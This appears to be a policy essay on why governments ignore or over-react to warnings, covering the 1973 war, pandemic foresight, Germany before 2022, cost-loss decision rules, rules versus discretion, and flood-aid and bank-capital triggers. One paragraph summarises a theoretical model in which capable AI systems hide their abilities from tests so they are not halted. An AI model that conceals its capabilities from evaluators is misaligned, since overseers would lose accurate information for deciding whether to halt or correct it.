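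The surprise of October 1973 was mainly a failure to warn, because Israel's analysts misread the signs it had collected. But an earlier false alarm had also weakened the case for responding. In May the Israeli command had thought an attack more likely than it did in October, and when none came, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and so could not sway his colleagues when he was right. Betts gives this account in a note, citing a private communication from the scholar Michael Handel.

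This case supports Copple's advice less than she suggests. If Israel had called up reservists whenever Egyptian troops gathered near the canal, it would have called them up for every yearly Egyptian exercise. A workable rule would have needed another warning sign, or a smaller first step than a call-up.

### The pandemic passage of 2008

The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the US government, published *Global Trends 2025* in 2008 and devoted page 75 to a possible pandemic. Mathew Burrows, the report's principal author, quotes the page in *US policymakers knew a pandemic was coming* (Atlantic Council, 2020). The page described a new disease that would probably emerge where people live densely and close to animals, as in many parts of China and Southeast Asia. A slow public health response would delay its recognition, and travellers with mild or no symptoms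 would carry it to other continents. In the worst case, tens of millions of Americans would die.

The warning reached policymakers. Burrows reports that policy planners at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council used the *Global Trends* series "religiously". The directors of national intelligence, who oversee the American intelligence agencies, repeated the warning in their annual threat assessments in 2009, 2010, 2013, 2017 and 2019. Officials of the outgoing Obama administration and the incoming Trump administration rehearsed their response to a flu pandemic together.

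The government nevertheless cut back some of the programmes that might have given early warning. The US Centers for Disease Control reduced its staff in China to three American experts and a few local employees. In September 2019, funding ended for PREDICT, a programme that had searched the world since 2009 for animal viruses that could infect people. A former science counsellor at the US embassy in Beijing believes that a full team in China would have had the local relationships to help in 2020. That is plausible, but Chinese officials were restricting information at the time, and more American staff might not have been able to obtain it.

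Burrows thinks leaders did not act because no mechanism connects foresight with policymaking. He wrote the ignored passage, so he is hardly neutral, but Dahl, who is not defending his own work, also thinks such warnings could not have been enough. The 2019 assessment covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change as well as disease, and gave leaders little basis for choosing among them. The 2008 passage gave no date and, at least in the part Burrows quotes, recommended no action.

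More specific warnings in early 2020 did not produce a quick response either. An intelligence briefer first told President Trump about the coronavirus on January 23, and said it did not appear very deadly. By the end of the month, according to Burrows, most of the president's morning intelligence concerned a possible pandemic. On February 7 Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu, but he took no decisive action. In Dahl's view, intelligence agencies failed to warn early on, and leaders then failed to respond. He adds that one president's attitude cannot explain why many other countries, and many American states, were also slow.

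### Germany before February 2022

American and British intelligence services warned their governments about three months ahead that Russia would attack Ukraine. They had reportedly warned Berlin too by the time a new German coalition took office in December 2021. *Caught off guard?* (Michaels, 2024) reconstructs what Germans heard and how they responded.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 3, 2021 | The *Washington Post*, drawing on intelligence that the US had made less secret, reports that Russia is planning a large offensive |
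| December 8 | Olaf Scholz's coalition takes office |
| February 16, 2022 | The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, tells parliament's defence committee that Russia could attack at any time but has not yet given the order |
| February 19 | Scholz tells the Munich Security Conference that taking Putin at his word leaves no reason for optimism, and that he refuses to do so |
| February 23 | The head of the BND, Bruno Kahl, arrives in Kyiv for talks; late that day Berlin calls its embassy staff home |
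| February 24 | Russia invades |

In these months Germany sent Ukraine helmets instead of weapons and was late to halt Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia. Officials told Michaels that they had expected Moscow to avoid an open invasion because Russia would lose so much. One had discounted the published American and British intelligence because its sources were secret. Outside experts whom the government sometimes consulted found that officials had little interest in discussing an invasion.

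Germans still dispute who failed. Kahl says that the BND was confident two weeks beforehand that a large invasion was coming, and that people had for years dismissed its warnings as "fearmongering". The vice chancellor, Robert Habeck, accused the BND of warning late and of misjudging Moscow's intentions early on. Michaels finds that the BND warned later than other Western services and seemed less sure of what Putin intended. But the government also had warnings from its allies, so the BND's doubts can explain only part of the government's inaction.

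The inaction also does not look like a considered decision. A government that had weighed the danger and judged it small could still have prepared for being wrong. Instead, the embassy in Kyiv stayed open until the eve of the invasion, and the intelligence chief had to make a 40-hour drive to leave Ukraine.

Michaels also reviewed 325 publications and media contributions by German researchers from the four months before the war, and concludes that most of their warnings were timely, accurate and convincing. But the warnings were probably less clear at the time. In mid-December one analyst called the risk of a large conventional invasion very small. Most of the experts she interviewed had warned of an invasion but thought or hoped until the end that it would not happen. Her method also left out academics who mostly gave their opinions orally, including a well-connected professor who took a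 softer line on Russia and whom ministers may have been listening to.

### Over-reaction, hindsight and warnings that worked

Leaders can also do harm by acting on a warning that turns out to be false. American intelligence agencies warned that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the United States invaded in 2003, but the weapons did not exist. Grønning and Stenslie note in their KCSI article that the war killed hundreds of thousands of people and created conditions for extremism to grow. They argue that false alarms can do as much harm as missed threats. Critics of the Bush administration reply that it selected intelligence to justify a war it already wanted. If so, the warnings were a pretext, and a leader's eagerness to believe a warning can be as dangerous as ignoring one.

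Leaders and officials over-react to natural hazards too. When an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010, European aviation authorities promptly followed a clear standing rule to avoid ash clouds, however thin the ash, although the rule had been written for a different situation. Flights fell by more than 80% within three days, and the airspace closure disrupted the plans of 10 million passengers and cost the industry over $1.7 billion. The authorities then changed how they measured ash and gradually reopened the airspace.

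People often apply the lesson of the last crisis to a new one that only resembles it, which can lead them to over-react or under-react. Because bird flu had been very lethal, health experts expected the worst from swine flu in 2009, and many countries over-reacted to a virus that proved no deadlier than ordinary flu. American central bankers, having coped with the collapse of internet shares in 2001, paid too little attention to the mortgage bubble that followed. Making leaders more receptive to every warning would reduce under-reaction but increase over-reaction, and nobody has established which is more common.

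This trade-off is hard to see because researchers usually start from a disaster and look back for warnings, which they nearly always find. Copple writes that "for every Ukraine", where American intelligence was right, there have been dozens of surprises like Pearl Harbor. But she does not count the warnings after which nothing happened, so her comparison cannot show how often leaders should have acted on a warning. Betts retells a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every prediction of war. "I was only wrong twice," he said. Both errors were catastrophic, but in any given year he had good reason to doubt predictions of war.

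Successful warnings can also be hard to recognise. If a state learns of a planned attack and mobilises, the attacker may call it off, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. The political scientist Avi Shlaim, quoted by Betts, calls this the "falsification" of the intelligence service's own prediction. Analysts may lose credibility as a result and warn more cautiously next time. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo thought that the public probably associated warning intelligence as a whole with failures such as Pearl Harbor.

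Some successful warnings do leave evidence. After the attacks of 2001 in the United States and 2005 in London, warnings led British authorities to make counterterrorism their top priority and greatly increase surveillance. In 2006 they broke up a plot to destroy transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. Grønning and Stenslie also count the American and British warnings about Ukraine as successful, although Russia invaded anyway, because the warnings gave leaders time to help Kyiv strengthen its defences. Their collection deliberately includes successes, which makes it more balanced than most of the literature. But because the editors chose its 16 cases, it cannot show how often leaders ignore warnings they should have heeded.

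### Attempts to force a response

Governments have most often responded to warning failures by reorganising. The United States created the CIA after Pearl Harbor and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence after September 11. Israeli reformers made six proposals after the 1973 war, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central unit to evaluate intelligence. Betts observes that each proposal had an American counterpart, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

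Another remedy is to protect dissent. Israel's official inquiry into the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission, recommended that intelligence analysis include more diverse and dissenting opinions. Yet more than a year before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023, Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for a large assault from Gaza, and officials dismissed it as "totally imaginative". Copple concludes that the same institutional faults had returned. The reform may have helped on other occasions nobody noticed, but it did not prevent the kind of error that had prompted it.

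Some services have tried to make warnings harder to overlook. Several case studies that Proctor reviews recommend issuing a warning as a separate document so that it does not get lost in routine reporting. The United States once had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning but abolished the post, and Dahl wanted it restored. Before the invasion of Ukraine, American officials went further and made some of their intelligence public. Other governments could then see what Washington believed, but the officials could not reveal how they knew it, and one German official gave this as the reason for discounting the intelligence.

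Burrows wants someone who does not represent a department's interests to sit with policymakers and remind them of the threats they are ignoring. Leon Fuerth, a former deputy national security adviser, had proposed a formal link between foresight and policy almost a decade earlier. According to Burrows, neither Republican nor Democratic administrations took up Fuerth's suggestions. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, blames slow responses in conflict prevention partly on "unclear triggers" and calls for clear thresholds for action, but does not describe a trial of such thresholds.

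Norway has come closer to linking warnings to responses. The law requires its intelligence service to warn the authorities of threats, although it does not thereby oblige anyone to act. When the service warned that Russia wanted to obtain sensitive technology by buying companies, lawmakers gave the government broad powers to intervene in activities that put national security at risk. Less than three years later, in March 2021, ministers used those powers to stop a Russian-linked takeover of Bergen Engines, whose products Norwegian services considered militarily valuable to Moscow. Ministers still had to decide to block the sale, but they already had the legal power to do so when the specific warning came.

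## When acting on a warning pays, and why to decide in advance

Copple and Dahl disagree about how good a warning must be before a leader should act on it. Users of weather forecasts have had an explicit answer for about a century, because they face the same kind of choice repeatedly. For example, a road authority must decide on a winter evening whether to spread grit before anyone knows if ice will form. Economists have also studied whether people in authority should make such choices in advance or keep their freedom to decide at the time.

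### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protection costs C and fully prevents a loss L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Anyone who protects pays C whatever happens. Anyone who does not protect pays L if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't, which averages out at p × L. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice on average when p × L is greater than C, or:

p > C/L

Richardson derives this rule for users of European weather forecasts in *Predictability and economic value* and traces the underlying model to the early twentieth century. Forecasters still use it. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, applies it to work out how much money the forecasts could save.

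If protection costs £2 million and the loss would be £50 million, the cut-off is 4%. A warning that puts the chance at 10% then justifies action, since the expected loss is £5 million. Across a hundred such warnings, protecting every time costs £200 million, while never protecting costs about £500 million, because the event happens about ten times. On the other ninety or so occasions, someone who follows the rule correctly will seem to have over-reacted and wasted the money.

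Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* retells the fable in these terms. C is mostly the work the villagers leave undone when they run to help, and L is the loss of part of the flock. They suggest the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. A false alarm is some evidence against trusting the person who raised it, but weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If ten independent warnings each correctly give a 10% chance of the event, all ten will be false alarms about a third of the time. A single false alarm, such as the one that discredited David Elazar in May 1973, is very weak evidence against the next warning.

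Real cut-offs are often low. Richardson collects estimates of C/L from several trades: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. A forecaster who issues a plain yes or no in effect chooses one cut-off for everybody, even though their ratios differ. When Richardson examined a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead, users with a ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. A forecast that gives a probability lets each user apply their own cut-off. Many horizon scans give neither a probability nor a yes or no, and a reader who learns only that a threat is "serious" cannot use the rule.

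### Who bears the loss

The person who decides rarely bears the whole loss. If an official pays the full cost of protection but would suffer only a fifth of the loss, the official's own loss is 10. The cut-off then rises to 2/10, or 20%, so the official will ignore the 10% warning.

| Chance of the event | Expected loss to society | Should society pay 2? | Expected loss to the official | Will the official pay 2? |
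|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 | No | 0.3 | No |
| 8% | 4 | Yes | 0.8 | No |
| 10% | 5 | Yes | 1 | No |
| 25% | 12.5 | Yes | 2.5 | Yes |

An official who also bore a fifth of the cost of acting would be back at 4%, because the two fractions cancel. The problem arises when the decision maker bears a larger share of the cost of acting than of the cost of not acting. A mayor takes the blame alone for an unnecessary evacuation, but can blame a flood partly on previous mayors, other agencies and the weather.

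Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the usual inference that voters do not care about prevention. In large national surveys, most respondents wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other measures.

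Both findings can be true if voters hear little about preparedness and so cannot reward it. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than preparedness. Under the cost-loss rule, this mistaken belief matters as much as a correct one would, because officials act on the share of the loss they expect to bear.

Companies can have the same problem. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer who may not bear all the harm a technology does to others, or who gains disproportionately if it turns out well. Such a developer will expand the technology on evidence that would make a regulator stop, even if both interpret it the same way.

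### What a report is worth

The rule can also be used to value a report. A report's decision value is how much the reader lowers expected losses, including the cost of protection, by choosing after reading it rather than before. That value is zero if the report cannot change the choice.

With the same figures, if the chance of the event is 1% before any report, the expected loss is 0.5, so nobody should spend 2 to prevent it. A scan might then move the estimate to either 0.5% or 3%. The higher estimate is six times the lower, and the scan may be entirely accurate, but both estimates are below the 4% threshold, so the reader does nothing in either case and the scan's decision value is zero.

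A second scan raises the estimate to 8% a tenth of the time and lowers it slightly otherwise. At 8% the expected loss is 4, so paying 2 for protection saves 2 on average. The scan's decision value is 0.1 × (0.08 × 50 − 2) = 0.2, about two-fifths of the 0.48 that knowing for certain whether the event would happen would be worth. But the scan is worth nothing to the official with a 20% cut-off, because its estimate never exceeds 8%. Changing what the official stands to lose would help here, while improving the analysis would do little.

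Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply the same reasoning to companies that test AI systems already in use. They show that a finding has no value exactly when the best repair is the same whatever the finding is. This happens when the company has no engineers free to make repairs or has fixed its repair schedule in advance. They suggest checking whether findings pile up unanswered, which means the company lacks the capacity to act, or whether staff deal with each one as it arrives, which means it lacks information. They derive these results mathematically and do not test them on their data. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an AI evaluation before building it.

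A report with a decision value of zero can still be useful. If two independent reports would each raise the estimate from 1% to 3% on their own, together they raise it to nearly 9%, well over the cut-off. Scanners who collect weak signals rely on this accumulation, but it works only if somebody keeps the first report and combines it with the second. The calculation also leaves out any lasting change in how readers think, which many foresight practitioners consider the main benefit.

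### Why an early choice can differ from a late one

Someone who knows C, L and the cut-off may still not follow the rule if they wait for the warning before deciding, even though nothing in the calculation has changed.

One reason is that costs become more vivid when it is time to act. When planners write a rule for evacuating a resort, the cost is a figure in a table. When the warning comes, hotel owners telephone the mayor, while the people an evacuation would save do not yet know that they need it. Woocher observes that policymakers prefer the risk of a large later loss to a certain loss now, which would also make them reluctant to evacuate.

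People also reinterpret the evidence. Before a reading arrives, nobody knows whom it will inconvenience, so planners can discuss fairly calmly what a given level would mean. Once it arrives, anyone who would have to pay for protection has a reason to question the instrument, the sample or the definition. Some of these objections will be correct, but officials who look for faults only in alarming readings will, on average, end up with estimates that are too low. In the example, lowering the estimate from 10% to 3% is enough to make inaction seem right.

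Waiting a week is worthwhile only if the week's evidence might show that protection is unnecessary, and if that chance is worth more than the expected loss from waiting. Suppose the 10% risk of losing 50 falls evenly over ten weeks, at about 1% a week. Waiting one week then carries an expected loss of 1% of 50, or 0.5. An official might choose to wait because 0.5 is less than the 2 that protection costs, but an official who waits a week and then acts still has to pay the 2. The comparison also comes out the same way the next week, so an official who keeps relying on it never acts and runs the whole 10% risk.

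### Rules and discretion

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives another reason to decide in advance, which applies even when officials are calm and well informed. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If sensible people knew it would never build flood defences there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses are standing, the government will do best to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for dams and levees. The government makes the best decision available each time, yet the outcome is worse than if a law had prohibited the houses.

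Their main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment, u, depends on the gap between the inflation people expect, xᵉ, and actual inflation, x:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here λ is a positive constant and u* is the economy's natural rate of unemployment. If people expect low inflation, a central bank can reduce unemployment by letting inflation rise above what they expect. But people who understand the bank's incentives expect the higher inflation from the start. The two inflation terms then cancel, so the country has more inflation while unemployment stays at u*. The fault is that the policymaker takes people's expectations as given when the policy itself has shaped them. Kydland and Prescott stress that this is "not due to myopia", since the policymaker considers the whole future.

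Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years*, identifies two conditions for the problem: people's present choices must depend on what they expect the government to do, and those choices must affect others. A hurricane meets neither condition, because its path does not depend on when people expect a mayor to evacuate. For natural hazards, the reason to decide in advance is therefore mostly the pressure of the moment, except where people choose how much to put at risk, as on the flood plain. For banks, both the pressure of the moment and people's expectations are reasons to decide in advance. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, point out that bankers who expect supervisors to be lenient will let their capital, the owners' stake in the bank, fall further. An AI developer who expects a regulator to back down has a similar incentive to build a system before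 settling any objections to it.

Stokey adds that rules protect against officials who are short-sighted, misguided or greedy, and thinks many of the worst policy errors come from incompetence or lobbying. A simple rule restricts such officials a great deal and good ones only a little. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were simple enough to make any departure obvious, and hard to change except in an emergency. They suggested that Congress might pass monetary and fiscal policy rules that took effect only after two years.

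### The case against fixed rules

Kydland and Prescott showed in 1977 that a binding rule affects other people's expectations in a way that an official with discretion cannot copy. Before then, as the economist Stanley Fischer observed, discretion seemed better than rules, because an official who was free to choose could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would have required. Discretion does still let officials respond to facts that nobody foresaw. Buol and Vaughan give the example of a river that hardly ever floods. A rule against all flood relief would leave flood victims there with nothing, even though they had ignored no warning.

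The people who write a rule can also choose the wrong threshold. If they set it at 15% when the correct cut-off is 4%, every 10% warning they ignore costs 3 on average. If they set it at 1%, every 2% warning they act on wastes 1. When the loss is much larger than the cost of protection, setting the threshold too high usually costs more than setting it too low, but a low threshold can produce so many false alarms that people stop following the rule.

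Good thresholds also take work to find. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares precise legal rules with looser standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care. Rules typically cost more to write but less to apply, so a precise rule is more worthwhile for something that happens every winter than for something that may happen once. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* identifies another advantage of deciding later. A regulator who first watches what firms do can infer what compliance costs them and set a more suitable requirement. But firms that guessed the requirement wrong must then pay to adjust.

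People who know a threshold can also game it. A bank can arrange its accounts to report capital just above the limit, and a developer can test a model less thoroughly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies this concern to AI systems themselves. In its model, humans halt an AI system if a test shows it to be too capable. The system gains V from continuing, and testers catch concealment with probability η. If a system loses less than (1 − η)V by hiding its ability, every highly capable system hides it, including those whose aims match what humans want, and the test no longer reveals capability. This theoretical result assumes systems that value continuing and does not show how current models behave, but it implies that a harsher response to a test result makes cheating more attractive unless testers also get better at detecting it.

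Firms still have an incentive to cheat when an official decides case by case, since they can lobby or mislead the official. But they have a harder time aiming just below the threshold for action if nobody has set one.

### When each approach works better

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe give the clearest formal answer in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005). They consider a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public does not, but is also tempted to create surprise inflation. The best arrangement is to cap inflation and let the bank choose any rate below the cap. The stronger the temptation is compared with the importance of the bank's private knowledge, the tighter the cap should be. If the temptation is severe and the knowledge unimportant, the bank should have no discretion.

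For warnings, this favours a fixed trigger when officials have strong reasons to delay and the measurement captures most of what they would want to know. Discretion works better when officials will learn a lot at the last minute that nobody could have anticipated when writing a rule. Buol and Vaughan add that the officials should be independent enough to resist pressure and have a reputation for keeping their word. Stokey explains that reputation can partly replace a rule, but only if outsiders can see what officials do. In her model, a central bank may do better to commit to an exchange rate, which everyone can observe, than to a rate of money growth that tracks inflation more closely but is hard to monitor. Designers of triggers face a similar choice between a rough measure that anyone can check and a better one that only insiders can see.

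A default action with an override combines the two approaches. It lets officials respond to unforeseen facts, but if they can override the default without giving reasons or taking responsibility, the arrangement becomes ordinary discretion.

### Where the model breaks down

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and for new kinds of threat nobody has a reliable one. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days to which they gave a 10% chance, but nobody can check a forecast of the first engineered pandemic this way. A rough estimate may still be enough, because the decision depends only on whether the probability is above the cut-off. If experts' estimates run from 5% to 30% and the cut-off is 4%, the experts can agree to act without agreeing on the number. If the estimates run from 0.5% to 20%, the rule gives no clear answer, because they fall on both sides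 of the cut-off.

Committing in advance does not remove this uncertainty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who wants to limit both the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and the delay to AI development, without knowing how much protection safety research provides. In its scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would still need at least 17.2 months to meet the risk limit, and the deadline allows 30 months in total. The regulator can keep to both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is less productive, a rule that fixes the risk leads to longer delays, while one that fixes how the company divides its computing power leads to more risk. The figures depend heavily on one forecasting group's judgements, but whoever writes such a rule has to choose whether overestimating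 safety research will lead to more delay or more risk.

Action also seldom prevents the whole loss. Richardson's more general version of the rule divides the cost by the part of the loss that action can prevent. If sandbags would save only half of the 50, the cut-off doubles to 8%. Acting late often prevents less of the loss, so the cut-off may rise along with the probability while an official waits for a stronger warning.

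Averages can mislead anyone who cannot survive a bad outcome. At a 3% chance, the rule advises against spending 2 to avoid a loss of 50. That is sound advice for a road authority that faces hundreds of such nights, but poor advice for a farmer whose entire wealth is 50. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* course notes warn students about this kind of ruin. Richardson deals with it by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the person deciding, which lowers the cut-off for risk-averse people. This fails if the loss has no upper limit, as some people would say of human extinction. C/L then approaches zero and even the faintest warning justifies any finite cost, so the rule can no longer distinguish good warnings from bad ones.

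When losses are irreversible, the question also becomes how fast to proceed rather than whether to act. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a technology that nobody can scale back once it has spread, and whose dangers become clearer both with use and with time. Going slowly has option value because a regulator who has held the technology back can still stop if bad news arrives. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. Of the policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would follow without being bound to it, which weakens the case for binding officials. But they assume that the regulator always interprets new evidence correctly, and officials under pressure may not.

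## Fixed triggers in disaster aid, banking and flood planning

Aid agencies, bank supervisors and flood planners have all set rules that trigger action when a measurement reaches a chosen level. Some of these rules have since been tested in a real flood, financial crisis or pandemic. Under one rule, aid workers in Bangladesh got cash to families before a river peaked. A much more elaborate rule in American banking law made little measurable difference in the 2008 crisis, because it relied on a number that fell too late.

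| Scheme | What sets it off | What follows | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood cash, Bangladesh, 2020 | A forecast that the river will rise 0.85 m above the danger level | Payments to listed households | The trigger committed the aid agency to pay |
| Prompt corrective action, US, since 1991 | Low bank capital, in stages | Tougher and tougher measures, ending in closure | The supervisor, with the deposit insurer's agreement and written reasons |
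| Pandemic bonds, World Bank, 2017–20 | Cases, deaths, spread and growth, all at once | A payment to poor countries | An outside firm ruled on whether the conditions were met |
| Thames Estuary plan, since 2012 | Change in any of ten indicators | A review, and perhaps an earlier decision on new defences | The government, which still has to make the decision |

### Somalia in 2011 and Bangladesh in 2020

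From August 2010, forecasters at FEWS NET, a famine-warning network funded by the US government, warned of drought in the Horn of Africa. The rains failed late that year. In March 2011 the forecasters said famine was possible in southern Somalia if the next rains failed too. Those rains were also poor, but donors greatly increased their aid only after the United Nations declared a famine on July 20. Checchi and Robinson, in a 2013 study for FEWS NET and the UN's food agency, estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people, roughly half of them children under five.

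The UN did have a threshold for declaring famine, which is met when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished and at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. But by then the disaster has already happened, and crossing the threshold obliges nobody to pay. Money was also only part of the problem in Somalia. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and kept out major aid agencies, and donors feared breaking American anti-terrorism law if aid reached the group. An earlier trigger would have released funds, but agencies could not have spent them everywhere.

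In Bangladesh, aid agencies agreed in advance which forecast would release money, what they would do with it, and that the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund would supply it. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the plan worked in July 2020. The plan had two triggers, both based on forecasts for a single gauge on the Jamuna River. On July 4, the ten-day forecast showed a more than 50% chance of a flow seen about once in five years. That set off the preparations, and the World Food Programme (WFP) began telephoning households to check their details. On July 11, the five-day forecast passed 20.35 metres, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, and this committed the WFP to pay.

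It sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks' spending on food, to 23,434 households. More than half of the payments went out on July 14, three days before the forecast peak at the gauge. The average household received the money a week before the water peaked in its own village. In the previous year's flood, cash from the same UN fund arrived 100 days after the peak. According to the Anticipation Hub, a network for agencies that do this kind of work, the 2020 payment was the fastest in the fund's history.

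The researchers could not randomise who got the money, so they used households left out by an accident of the rollout as a comparison group. The WFP had time to sign up only one of the country's 16 mobile payment companies, bKash, and households on the same lists without a working bKash account got nothing. Ten to twelve weeks later, the researchers telephoned 6,803 households that the WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded.

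| Outcome | Households without the payment | Difference with the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | +6 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 points |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | −18 points |

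Most of these effects are modest, unsurprisingly, since the payment covered two weeks' food and the flood lasted more than a month. The last effect is much larger, but it comes from a smaller survey in December, when people had to remember what they ate in July. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), reported a 36% fall in people going a day without food, while the 2026 article reports a 62% fall. The payment probably reduced hunger during the flood, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

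The two groups of households were similar, but those with working accounts were slightly better educated, and nobody had surveyed either group before the flood. Some of the gap in life satisfaction may also reflect the disappointment of people who saw their neighbours paid. By December, the gaps in children's meals and life satisfaction had closed, although adults in the paid households were eating better.

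A more basic limit is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it cannot show that money sent before a flood does more good than the same money sent a week after. For indirect evidence, the researchers compared villages where the water peaked sooner or later after the July 14 payment. Each extra day of notice was associated with slightly better results for life satisfaction and children's meals, but neither finding remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Newer trials are scarce. Pople and colleagues cite one by Mogge, Roeckert and Kraehnert (2025), of a payment to Mongolian herders before severe winter weather, and call for a direct test of early payments against fast ones made afterwards.

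The advantage over the usual response is easier to accept, because the telephone survey took place at about the time conventional aid would normally have arrived. The excluded households therefore show how people would have lived while waiting for that aid.

### Prompt corrective action in American banks

In the 1980s, American supervisors let many failing savings banks stay open, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a law on "prompt corrective action", which removes much of supervisors' discretion by tying their response to a bank's capital. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or their insurer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

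Supervisors sort banks into five categories using several capital ratios, and a bank that falls short on any one of them drops into a lower category. The levels below applied during the 2008 crisis. They are for the main ratio, except in the last row.

| Category | Level | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more of risk-weighted assets | No corrective steps |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | No plan to restore capital |
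| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; no dividends; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares or the dismissal of managers; no bonuses for top executives without approval |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | A receiver takes over within 90 days, unless the supervisor justifies something else |

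The override in the last row is unusually strict. Under the U.S. Code, a supervisor must get the FDIC's agreement to do anything other than close the bank or put it under official control, and must document why the alternative is better. The exception lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor justifies it again. If the bank is still in the bottom category about nine months after entering it, the supervisor must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets several tests of recovery and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable. When a failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, now usually $50 million, the supervisor's inspector general must investigate why and report, normally within six months.

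This law's first serious test came in 2008. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed the 569 banks that became undercapitalised between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. At the end of the period, another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and only 30 were open and out of trouble.

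Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rule, so GAO could roughly compare losses with and without it. The median loss to the fund was 27.7% of assets at failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1% at those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

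This comparison probably understates what the law achieved, because it includes only banks that failed. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and a bank that survived for that reason does not appear in the figures. The officials also said the 90-day deadline raises bids for a failing bank by giving buyers time to inspect it, and helps state regulators resist pressure to keep it open. GAO did not measure these benefits. Congress wanted to prevent losses to the fund, but more than 300 bank failures from 2007 onwards cost the fund almost $60 billion.

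GAO's main explanation is that capital is a lagging measure. Borrowers stop paying first, the bank records the loss later, and its capital falls after that. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, compared with 1% at healthy banks. The capital measure gave little warning, as nearly half the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less before they failed. Of the 270, 108 were already in one of the two lowest capital categories when they first triggered the rule.

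GAO built a statistical model that used earnings, bad loans, easily sold assets and unstable funding as well as capital. For early 2008, the model estimated that banks that failed without triggering the rule had an average 20% or so chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. GAO fitted the model to banks in that crisis, so it might be less accurate in the next one. But researchers had identified these indicators in the 1990s, so their fit to 2008 is less likely to be a coincidence.

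GAO found that more than 80% of 252 failed banks had been on a supervisor's watch list in their last two years, typically for 631 days before they failed. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Supervisors had detected and interpreted the problem, and the law left them free to act before capital fell, but they delayed. Their delay is stronger evidence for binding rules than anything the capital trigger achieved.

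The capital trigger again gave no warning in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. GAO found that both banks still had strong capital in 2022. But Silicon Valley Bank had roughly tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021, and both banks relied heavily on deposits too large for the FDIC to insure in full, which customers tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Supervisors had raised concerns as early as 2018. In August 2022, supervisors in San Francisco began work on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank, but GAO reports that they had not finished it when the bank failed the following March. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) estimates that the two failures may cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion.

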